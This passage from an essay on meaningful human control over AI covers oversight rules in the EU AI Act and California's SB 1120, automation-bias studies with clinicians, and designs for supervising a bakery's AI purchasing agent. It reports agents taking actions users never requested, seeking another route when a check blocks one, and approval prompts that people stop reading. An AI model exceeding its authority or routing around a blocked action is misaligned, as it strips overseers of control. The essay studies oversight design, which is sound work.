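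The two sides disagree about that last condition. If the promise of an overseer persuades a city council to buy a bad system, then the oversight rule is to blame for the errors she misses, and Green is right. If the council would have bought it anyway, the rule helps because she catches some errors. The answer probably differs between systems. The Uber case gives each side some support, since the company did use its reviewers as a defence and the court rejected it, but only on appeal. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, which would have adjusted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor to it.

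Nobody can yet measure how well oversight under Article 14 works, because no company has had to comply with it. The indirect evidence favours Green's first point. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) cites earlier research in which people oversaw algorithms poorly, and adds that results depend on the type of system, the overseers' training and whether they get enough information.

Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight is effective. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for hiring software like the supermarket's. The checklist covers what the designers did to reduce automation bias, how overseers are trained, whether the system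 learns from their disagreements, and whether more than one person oversees each case.

These are sensible questions, but Uber could have answered yes to the last one. An experiment would put applications with deliberately wrong scores into Marta's queue on an ordinary busy day and count how many she corrects. Companies will prefer the checklist because the experiment would have to be repeated when the software or her workload changed. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably interpret that word as requiring this kind of evidence.

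*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expects that until late 2027, contracts between companies will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. This seems too pessimistic for decisions about individuals, since the Amsterdam court examined that question under the GDPR. But the court did so only after the drivers had lost their accounts and sued. The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the delay to the AI Act, and White & Case reported in summer 2026 that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the amendments.

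## Medical AI: any clinician, a qualified one, or the patient

Medical researchers have run the kind of test that would show whether an overseer like Marta catches wrong scores. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

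| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch said he had expected the effect on beginners but was surprised by the effect on experts.

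The size of the drop may not carry over to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the experiment used no real AI, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they think is a machine's. The advice was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a real product with that error rate would not stay in use for long. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from the right ones helping.

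Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the two studies together suggest that who reads the image matters a good deal and that seniority alone isn't a safeguard.

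### Doctors and language models

The European AI Act calls for overseers who are competent and aware of automation bias. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, had both advantages, since they had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the advice unaltered, and for the other half the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors with flawed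 advice would have done better alone.

Doctors don't always follow bad advice, though. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw them chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI (a difference that could be chance). When the advice was poor, many doctors picked a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, and these adjusted plans were often good.

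The same doctors also showed automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the AI named in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without it, and the increase was about as large when the advice was bad. So one doctor can be critical of the AI in some cases and too ready to follow it in others.

The way software presented its advice made a difference in several trials, though not always as its designers hoped. Sivaraman and colleagues expected that listing treatments to avoid would leave doctors more room to think for themselves, but doctors who saw that list chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

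Citations can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a program's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The program helped them correct 110 wrong answers and led them to abandon 23 right ones. When doctors were right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the program, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to accept the program's answer may have judged its sources more favorably.

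*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors. Half the cases again contained planted errors, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The three models serve as a second check, like the second checker of a face match, but the doctor then relies on AI to tell her when to doubt AI advice.

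Doctors also leave good AI advice unused. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still below many AI systems working alone, and they often omitted suitable recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had included all of these, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's. The automated grading was strict about anything left unsaid, so some omissions may be steps that a doctor would take without writing them down.

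The studies above all used test cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The 9,691 patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Half the officers had a language model checking their records. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without, and the difference was not significant.

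Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 71.6%. These clinicians did not defer too readily to the AI. If the purpose of human control is safety, their freedom to ignore an alert probably made some of these decisions worse.

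### A licensed person must refuse

American health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and some use software to help. By the end of 2024, UnitedHealthcare and other insurers had faced class actions over their use of AI to deny claims, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024). Clearpol's *California SNF AI Rules in Effect Since Jan 1, 2025*, written for nursing home operators, describes health plans that cut short residents' stays based on an algorithm from the company naviHealth.

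California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) describes the association as the bill's sponsor. The act has governed how insurers make decisions since 1 January 2025 and leaves earlier denials to the courts.

As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* required a licensed physician to supervise the use of AI tools that inform decisions to approve, modify or deny care. One doctor monitoring a system that handled thousands of requests could have met that requirement. The final text, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), allows only a licensed professional to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Software may still assist, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains, but a person must make the decision. The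 legislature moved from requiring human control over the system to requiring it over each refusal, much as Article 36 wanted human control over each attack.

The rule requires a human only to deny a request, so it doesn't stop software from approving one by itself. That makes sense if the worry is that patients will go without care, but less sense for an unnecessary operation, which can also hurt someone.

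The law is less clear about which professional may refuse care. The California Legislature gave that power to a licensed physician or another licensed health professional "who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". If "competent" applies to both, a dermatologist may not refuse a heart operation. If it applies only to the second, any licensed physician may refuse any treatment, regardless of expertise. Under either reading, the person who refuses can work for the insurer, while the patient's own doctor, who has examined her, can only request the treatment.

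A reviewer who signs every refusal the software proposes would also satisfy that rule, although her share of the decision would be zero on Douer and Meyer's measure. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, as introduced, instead barred insurers' reviewers from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" of a refusal. That wording could lead to the same dispute that Uber's reviewers caused in Amsterdam over the word "solely".

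### What the patient knows

A careful, competent doctor may lack a fact that only the patient can supply. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that a medical system is not under meaningful human control if it excludes such knowledge. Epistemic justice is the fair treatment of people as sources of knowledge. In a typical breach, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate.

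Their main example is NarxCare, software that scores American patients on their risk of opioid addiction. Its makers haven't fully disclosed how it works, but critics report that it counts a criminal record, a history of sexual assault, and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which people in the countryside may have to make. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for visiting many doctors and pharmacies had cancer. A hospital sent home a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, because of a high score that was later found to include medicine for her pet.

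Pozzi and Santoni de Sio build on the tracking condition:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
2. It can't respond to reasons that never reach it.
3. Some of the relevant reasons, such as what a patient's pain is like and why she travelled, can come only from her.
4. So if doctors and software discount what she tells them, the system fails the tracking condition.

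Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways a patient's own account can be left out. Doctors may treat her as an object to extract data from, using her scans and records but not what she says. After enough dismissals, she may lose confidence in her ability to explain. Or she may be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects nobody to take her seriously. Better training data would not solve the last two problems, because the missing information was never recorded. Their argument is limited to cases like pain management, and they accept that a patient's testimony may matter little when software reads an X-ray.

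The score also constrains doctors. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal liability and even losing her licence. She formally makes the decision, but it is safer for her to follow the score. Unlike the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, she may know that the score is wrong.

### A source of reasons or a holder of control

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio write that patients are "entitled to relevant forms of control", and leave what kind and how much to further work. But their argument supports only a weaker claim, that the system must respond to the patient's reasons. A system can do this for someone who controls nothing, just as a good vet responds to a dog's pain. A separate condition, tracing, identifies who is in control, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio leave open whether it could cover patients.

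They are firmer about doctors. In a footnote they say that physicians in particular must hold control, and that it isn't enough to trace responsibility to just any human behind the system, such as the lawmakers who made its use compulsory. Santoni de Sio's original account with van den Hoven required only that there be at least one suitable person, so in medicine he has moved from the some-person reading to the right-person reading.

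Consent already gives patients one strong form of control, the power to stop a treatment, but it doesn't let them obtain one. It therefore doesn't help when NarxCare or the insurers' software leads to treatment being withheld. To have any control over that decision, a patient would need to be able to see and correct the data about her and make someone else reconsider it.

### The case for the clinician

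The natural objection to giving patients more than this is that the clinician is responsible for the result. Opioids can kill, and a patient dependent on them may describe her pain inaccurately, intentionally or not. If the patient controlled the prescription while the doctor remained responsible for it, the doctor, like Elish's operators, would be blamed for something they couldn't control. Doctors also have the training that the tracing condition requires, which most patients lack.

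Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, adds that a patient's word doesn't always deserve the weight she wants it to have. Airline passengers have a great interest in a safe flight, but nobody wrongs them by not asking them how to fly the plane. If a well-tested program predicted addiction better than patients and doctors did, it could be right to follow the program. Hummel agrees that NarxCare is not such a program, because independent evidence for its accuracy is poor and its errors affect some groups more than others. He also denies that meaningful human control always puts epistemic justice first, since doctors must weigh it against other values such as benefit to the patient.

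Hummel also argues that discounting someone's testimony is an epistemic injustice, in Fricker's sense, only if prejudice causes it, and that few researchers have checked whether it does. A tired doctor who trusts the score too much may have no prejudice. This is a fair criticism of the word "injustice", but it doesn't weaken the argument about control much. If the doctor never hears that the medicine was for a pet, the decision doesn't track that fact, whatever her reason for not listening.

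The argument from responsibility also assumes that the doctor is free to use her judgement. *Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in *The Lancet*, argues that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning algorithms properly, and that current rules still hold individuals responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) finds it unclear who bears clinical responsibility once doctors delegate to algorithms they can't verify. If responsibility is the reason for leaving control with the doctor, the law has to protect a doctor who prescribes against a score and records why.

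It seems best to divide control between patient and clinician. Hummel distinguishes between setting a medical problem, which includes deciding what counts as success, and solving it. Patients have a strong claim to a say in setting the problem, because whether less pain is worth some risk of dependence is partly a question of what they value. The clinician can still choose the drug and dose. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* similarly treats patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting the software's output.

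### Three designs

| Who must have control | Whose input the software accepts | Who can overrule it | What it shows, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clinician on duty | That clinician's notes and the patient's record | That clinician | Advice and warnings, to the clinician |
| A qualified professional | The same, plus her own assessment | Only someone qualified for the case | The data and reasons, to her; her name and reasons, to the patient |
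| The clinician, with rights for the patient | The same, plus the patient's account and corrections | The clinician; the patient can refuse treatment or demand another review | The data behind the advice, to both |

Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, built something close to the first design. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a system that works in the background and shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice and red when the clinician must review the decision. It was meant to preserve clinicians' autonomy, and patients didn't see it, according to ReachMD. Since clinicians often ignored valid red alerts, the system could reasonably ask them for a short reason before they dismiss one.

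In the second design, the software must identify who is logged in and what she is qualified to decide. Under the stricter reading of SB 1120, it would hold a proposed refusal until a suitable specialist had decided on it. It could also ask for her opinion before showing its recommendation. That may not protect her judgement much, because the dermatologists in Chanda's study all recorded an answer first and still often abandoned a correct one when a source seemed to support the program. But the record would let an inspector see how often she changes her mind, and in which direction.

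The third design needs a screen for the patient. If the woman with endometriosis had seen a list of the prescriptions behind her score, she could have pointed out that one of them was for her pet. Someone seeking drugs might use the screen to learn how to lower a score, so the software might show patients the data it holds about them but not the weight it gives each item. The software would also need a place for the patient's explanation, which the doctor has to open before refusing her, and a way to send the case to a second doctor who hasn't seen the score.

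## An AI agent acting for a user: the design under each reading

The software in the Kenyan clinics could only advise, so a person had to act before its advice could affect a patient. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf, acts by itself. Suppose a bakery chain gives one to Tess, its ingredient buyer. It reads her email, compares prices, places orders and writes to suppliers in her name. One evening the usual mill runs out of oat flour, and the AI agent finds another mill with a good price. The new flour may contain traces of hazelnut, and the chain sells its oat bread as nut-free.

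Most of what the AI agent does matters very little, but somebody ought to control the more serious outcomes. This order could kill a customer, and the agent could also send one supplier another's confidential prices or commit the chain to a two-year contract.

### Who has a claim to control it

Tess has the most obvious claim to control, because the AI agent acts in her name and she knows what she asked for. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the common law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person is subject to that person's control. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the AI agent must ask the user, and whether it may pass work to other AI agents. The user also can't easily see what the AI agent is doing.

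But Tess buys flour with the chain's money, under authority the chain gave her. The chain can limit that authority, and she can't give the AI agent any power she doesn't have. If the chain's rules reserve ingredient changes for its food safety manager, Tess can't authorise one by clicking a button.

The developer knows nothing about the oat flour, but it decides which actions wait for Tess's approval and what she sees when they do. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for many users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users can switch back, and a company's administrators can lock the setting for all their staff. So the developer, the employer and the user each help decide how much control the user has.

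Customers with allergies, suppliers and the colleagues whose messages the AI agent reads also have a claim, but like the people who drink the town's water, they have a stronger claim to be protected and heard than to make the decision. Some users already treat other people's interests differently from their own. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets an AI agent run unattended on all his own code but checks each item himself when it reviews other teams' work for him.

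### In control of what

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal can't be something that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. On this account, control requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
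- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate goals that fit the main one.

Control is relative to who has it and at what level. Both people and organisations can set goals, and people can set theirs within an organisation. A delivery company sets routes and schedules, while each driver sets goals about driving a truck and handing over the right parcels. The driver checks his brakes but didn't design them. If he gets lost, he no longer controls his route, but the company may still control its deliveries as a whole.

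On the evening of the flour order, Tess could be in control at her level, since she wanted oat flour at a good price and got it, but the chain would have lost control of the allergens in its bread. Conversely, a monthly spending cap could keep the chain in control of its budget while Tess has no idea what the AI agent is buying. A claim that a human controls the AI agent should therefore specify which human and which outcome.

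The definition helps a designer describe an arrangement, but choosing one requires a further argument, because Ines, the intruder at the waterworks, would pass the definition's test.

### What people do with approval prompts

The simplest minimum would be for the AI agent to ask Tess before every action. Programmers have worked this way for some time, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless.

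To find out whether people were reading approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that constant approval doesn't work. He notes that the check still missed 11%, and wants more independent evidence that it can withstand malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

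Using both the check and the testers would have blocked 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than the check alone. The check let 116 through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If the errors had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16. As with two people comparing the same faces, the cases that one checker misses seem to be harder for the other.

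People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and argues that rules shouldn't require a human to approve every action.

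The conclusion about approval seems right, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the AI agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also looked at individual actions by other companies' AI agents built on its models. A human seemed to be in the loop for 73% of them, which is probably too high, because the software that sorted the actions sometimes detected a human where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, so reserving human attention for these would take very little of it.

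Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Tess isn't a programmer, so the closest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, compared with 53.9% for people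 who saw only the actions an automated reviewer passed on to them.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of actual control.

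Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and people can welcome unrequested help in their own affairs. But the flour isn't only Tess's own affair, because she has no right to waive the promise to customers.

Approval requests are often useless. Most show only the raw command on a single line, the least informative form in use, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files. Of these, 80 involved actions that users had set to automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that told users too little. A user who approves a setup script, for example, approves everything the script contains.

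By contrast, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people are reading the plans. A plan shows Tess what she needs to judge, such as "replace the oat flour with one from a new mill", and she is asked once instead of fifty times. So a few questions about serious matters, in terms the person answering understands, are a better minimum for control than a click for each action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks some actions, allows others, and sends the rest to a human, depending on how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

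### Four properties to build in

A design needs more than good questions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards.

1. **A defined moral domain.** Designers specify the situations in which the system can operate, as makers of self-driving cars already do, and also those in which it ought to. A hammer can be a weapon, but that isn't what it ought to be for. The bakery's AI agent can order any flour on the market, and the domain would exclude flour that breaks a promise to customers.
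2. **Compatible representations.** People and software need pictures of the task, the situation and each other's limits that fit together. If "oat flour" means a price and a weight to the software and a nut-free product to Tess, they will fail together without either one malfunctioning.
3. **Ability, authority and responsibility in proportion.** A person's authority shouldn't exceed her ability, and her responsibility shouldn't exceed her authority. If Tess can approve a new ingredient but can't read an allergen certificate, her authority is too great. If the chain then blames her for a decision she had no power to stop, so is her responsibility.
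4. **Links between actions and aware humans.** Anyone who makes a morally serious decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it. Afterwards, anyone examining an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. For this, the system has to log people's decisions as well as its own actions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property may require more than the original tracing condition. The stricter requirement seems to be an improvement, because a responsible person whom nobody can find is of little help to a customer in hospital.

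The first property is the hardest to apply to a general assistant. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, point out that such assistants could do almost anything, so it is unclear how large the domain is, what duties apply in it and who decides. Applying the property is easier for a company than for a private user, because the company can write down what purchasing involves. But its food safety manager and finance manager may disagree about what to include.

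The four properties refer to "relevant humans" without specifying who should have control, so the chain must determine who those humans are. Kuilman (2025) similarly argues in *AI that Glitters is not Gold* that tracing also requires a moral standard, because knowing who caused an outcome and who understood the system isn't enough to identify the responsible person.

### A refusal that carries a reason

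A person with ability and authority still needs a way to use them, and "approve" and "deny" are crude options. Veluwenkamp and the philosopher Stefan Buijsman propose that designers let operators contest a system's output by introducing defeaters, which in the theory of knowledge are considerations that remove the support for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is wrong, such as a laboratory test that found hazelnut in the flour. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, such as the mill's product sheet being three years old.

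To use this, Tess must be able to see that the recommendation rests on the product sheet, and she needs the time and authority to act on her doubt. The software must then change its recommendation to fit. This suits AI agents particularly well, because denying one action often doesn't solve the problem. When the automated check in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route. That helps if the first route was the only problem, but if Tess denies the order without giving a reason, the agent may turn to a third mill whose flour also contains nuts. A reason such as "no flour with traces of nuts" rules out both mills' flour. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach.

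An operator can contest a warning only with a defeater she knows about, so Tess needs to see the certificate. Her defeater may also be a bad one. If she overrides an allergen warning with "we've bought from this mill before", the software has responded to her reason, but a customer may still die. The right to contest a warning should therefore depend on who is contesting it.

### People further from the screen

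Tess can't correct everything from her position. If the developer leaves allergens out of the request, she won't know what to ask. Calvert's framework, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), arranges people, organisations and processes in layers by how close they are to the technology. Calvert criticises a framework for weapons that includes only the operator, because many other people influence what a weapon does.

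The layers also differ in how, and how quickly, people exert control. In the work on self-driving cars that Calvert builds on, people close to the vehicle improve their control through experience and training, while designers and regulators exert it by deliberately changing the system or its rules. At the bakery, Tess can stop an order in seconds. The food safety manager might need an hour to check a certificate, and the chain's administrator can change the settings for every buyer in an afternoon. The developer can redesign the request in its next release, and lawmakers may take years to change the labelling rules.

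Those in the chain can use this list to check whether each kind of failure has someone who can fix it in time. But a list of everyone who has some control can also hide that nobody has enough, as with the Patriot's trainers, engineers and crew. So each design below has to give a particular person enough control.

### Any trained buyer

The chain could satisfy the some-person reading with a shared queue. The AI agent sends its questions to the purchasing team, and whichever trained buyer is on duty answers. Any buyer can stop the agent. Each buyer needs her own login, so the log shows who decided.

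This design is cheap and quick. A week has 168 hours, so five people working 40 hours each can keep one buyer on duty around the clock. The design prevents the AI agent from acting unwatched while Tess is on holiday.

The design is weakest when one buyer hands over to another. Suppose a buyer denies the flour order and goes home, and the AI agent asks her replacement. If each buyer independently has a 60% chance of refusing, a request put to three of them in turn has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of being approved. So one buyer's refusal, and her reason for it, must bind the whole team until someone with the authority to lift it does so. Buyers who share a queue are also tempted to leave hard questions to each other, so the software should assign each question to one buyer at a time.

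Even then, a buyer who understands the allergen warning might approve the flour because the shops need bread, and accept the blame if anyone falls ill. Someone would be responsible for each serious outcome, but the decision was the food safety manager's to make.

### The person whose decision it is

The right-person design sends each serious action to the person who ought to decide it. Tess decides ordinary orders, the food safety manager decides on new ingredients, and the finance manager decides on long contracts. The AI agent has its own login and only the permissions that Tess's job and the task require. If it used her password, the ordering system couldn't distinguish her decisions from the AI agent's, so the log wouldn't show who made each one. The software checks a person's current role at every decision, so a manager who changes jobs loses the old job's powers. This guards against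 control misalignment, in which the wrong person holds control.

If the food safety manager doesn't answer, the question goes to a deputy she has appointed, whose authority expires on a set date. If neither answers, the order waits. Anyone at the chain can pause the AI agent, but only the person responsible for the action can let it continue. Pausing a purchase is usually safe, which makes control easier here than in air defence.

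Some orders will have to wait until morning, though, because keeping all three roles on duty around the clock would take 15 people, far too many for a bakery.

The design also depends on sorting actions correctly, as the Patriot's rules depended on classifying aircraft. Yan built software that sorted an AI agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated rules against each kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It also sorted tools rather than individual actions, so it would treat "place an order" the same for flour and for paper bags. The chain can avoid much of this with a cruder rule that holds any ingredient whose product code isn't on the food safety manager's list, because the software then only has to check the code.

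### Only Tess

If Tess is the one human the same-person reading requires, every question goes to her, and the AI agent stops when she isn't available. If she works 40 hours a week, she can cover 24% of the week. Colleagues may have an emergency stop, but they can't approve anything.

This design prevents a failure that the other two allow. Suppose one person approves a new flour for biscuits that aren't sold as nut-free, and another later approves a cheaper plan to bake them on the same line as the oat bread. Each decision is reasonable given what that person knows. Someone who had seen both would notice that the bread is no longer nut-free. The people who set limits on the Patriot without knowing about each other's choices made this kind of error.

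The drawback of having Tess see everything is that she would also have to answer the fiftieth request of the day. The AI agent would have to work more slowly and combine its questions into a few plans. Tess would need to understand allergens, contracts and privacy as well as prices. If the chain can't train her in all of these, it has to take some tasks away from the AI agent, perhaps including any change of ingredient. When she leaves the company, an ordinary handover would not be enough, and the chain would have to close the AI agent's open tasks and start again with a new person, who would read the old log first.

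| | Any trained buyer | The person whose decision it is | Only Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Personal login and training | Login and current role, at each decision | One named person |
| Permissions | Those of any buyer | Those of Tess's job; the rest wait for the right role | Only what Tess can understand |
| Escalation | Whoever is on duty | The responsible manager, then a deputy | Tess, or the AI agent waits |
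| Handover | At every shift, with refusals and reasons | Only to appointed deputies, for a limited time | None; a new person starts afresh |
| Stop authority | Any buyer can stop and restart | Anyone can pause; the responsible person restarts | Tess; others in an emergency |
| Logs | Who was on duty and what she decided | The same, plus her role and what she saw | One continuous record that Tess reviews |
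| Staffing | About five people for constant cover | Managers and deputies, on call | One person for each AI agent |
| Main cost | Some decisions by the wrong person | Delay, and work to keep roles up to date | Little output, and one tired person |
| Failure it prevents | Actions that nobody controls | Decisions by someone without the authority | Decisions that are harmful only in combination |

The bakery can use different designs for different decisions. The queue seems good enough for ordinary orders, because a mistake costs little and the chain can usually return the goods. New ingredients, long contracts and confidential data are worth the delay of finding the right person. Tess could read the whole log once a week to look for decisions that don't fit together. A week is too long to wait if the bread is already on the shelves, so the software should also alert her whenever an approved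 change affects a product sold as nut-free. Since the food safety manager sleeps at night, the chain should keep a few days' supply of oat flour.
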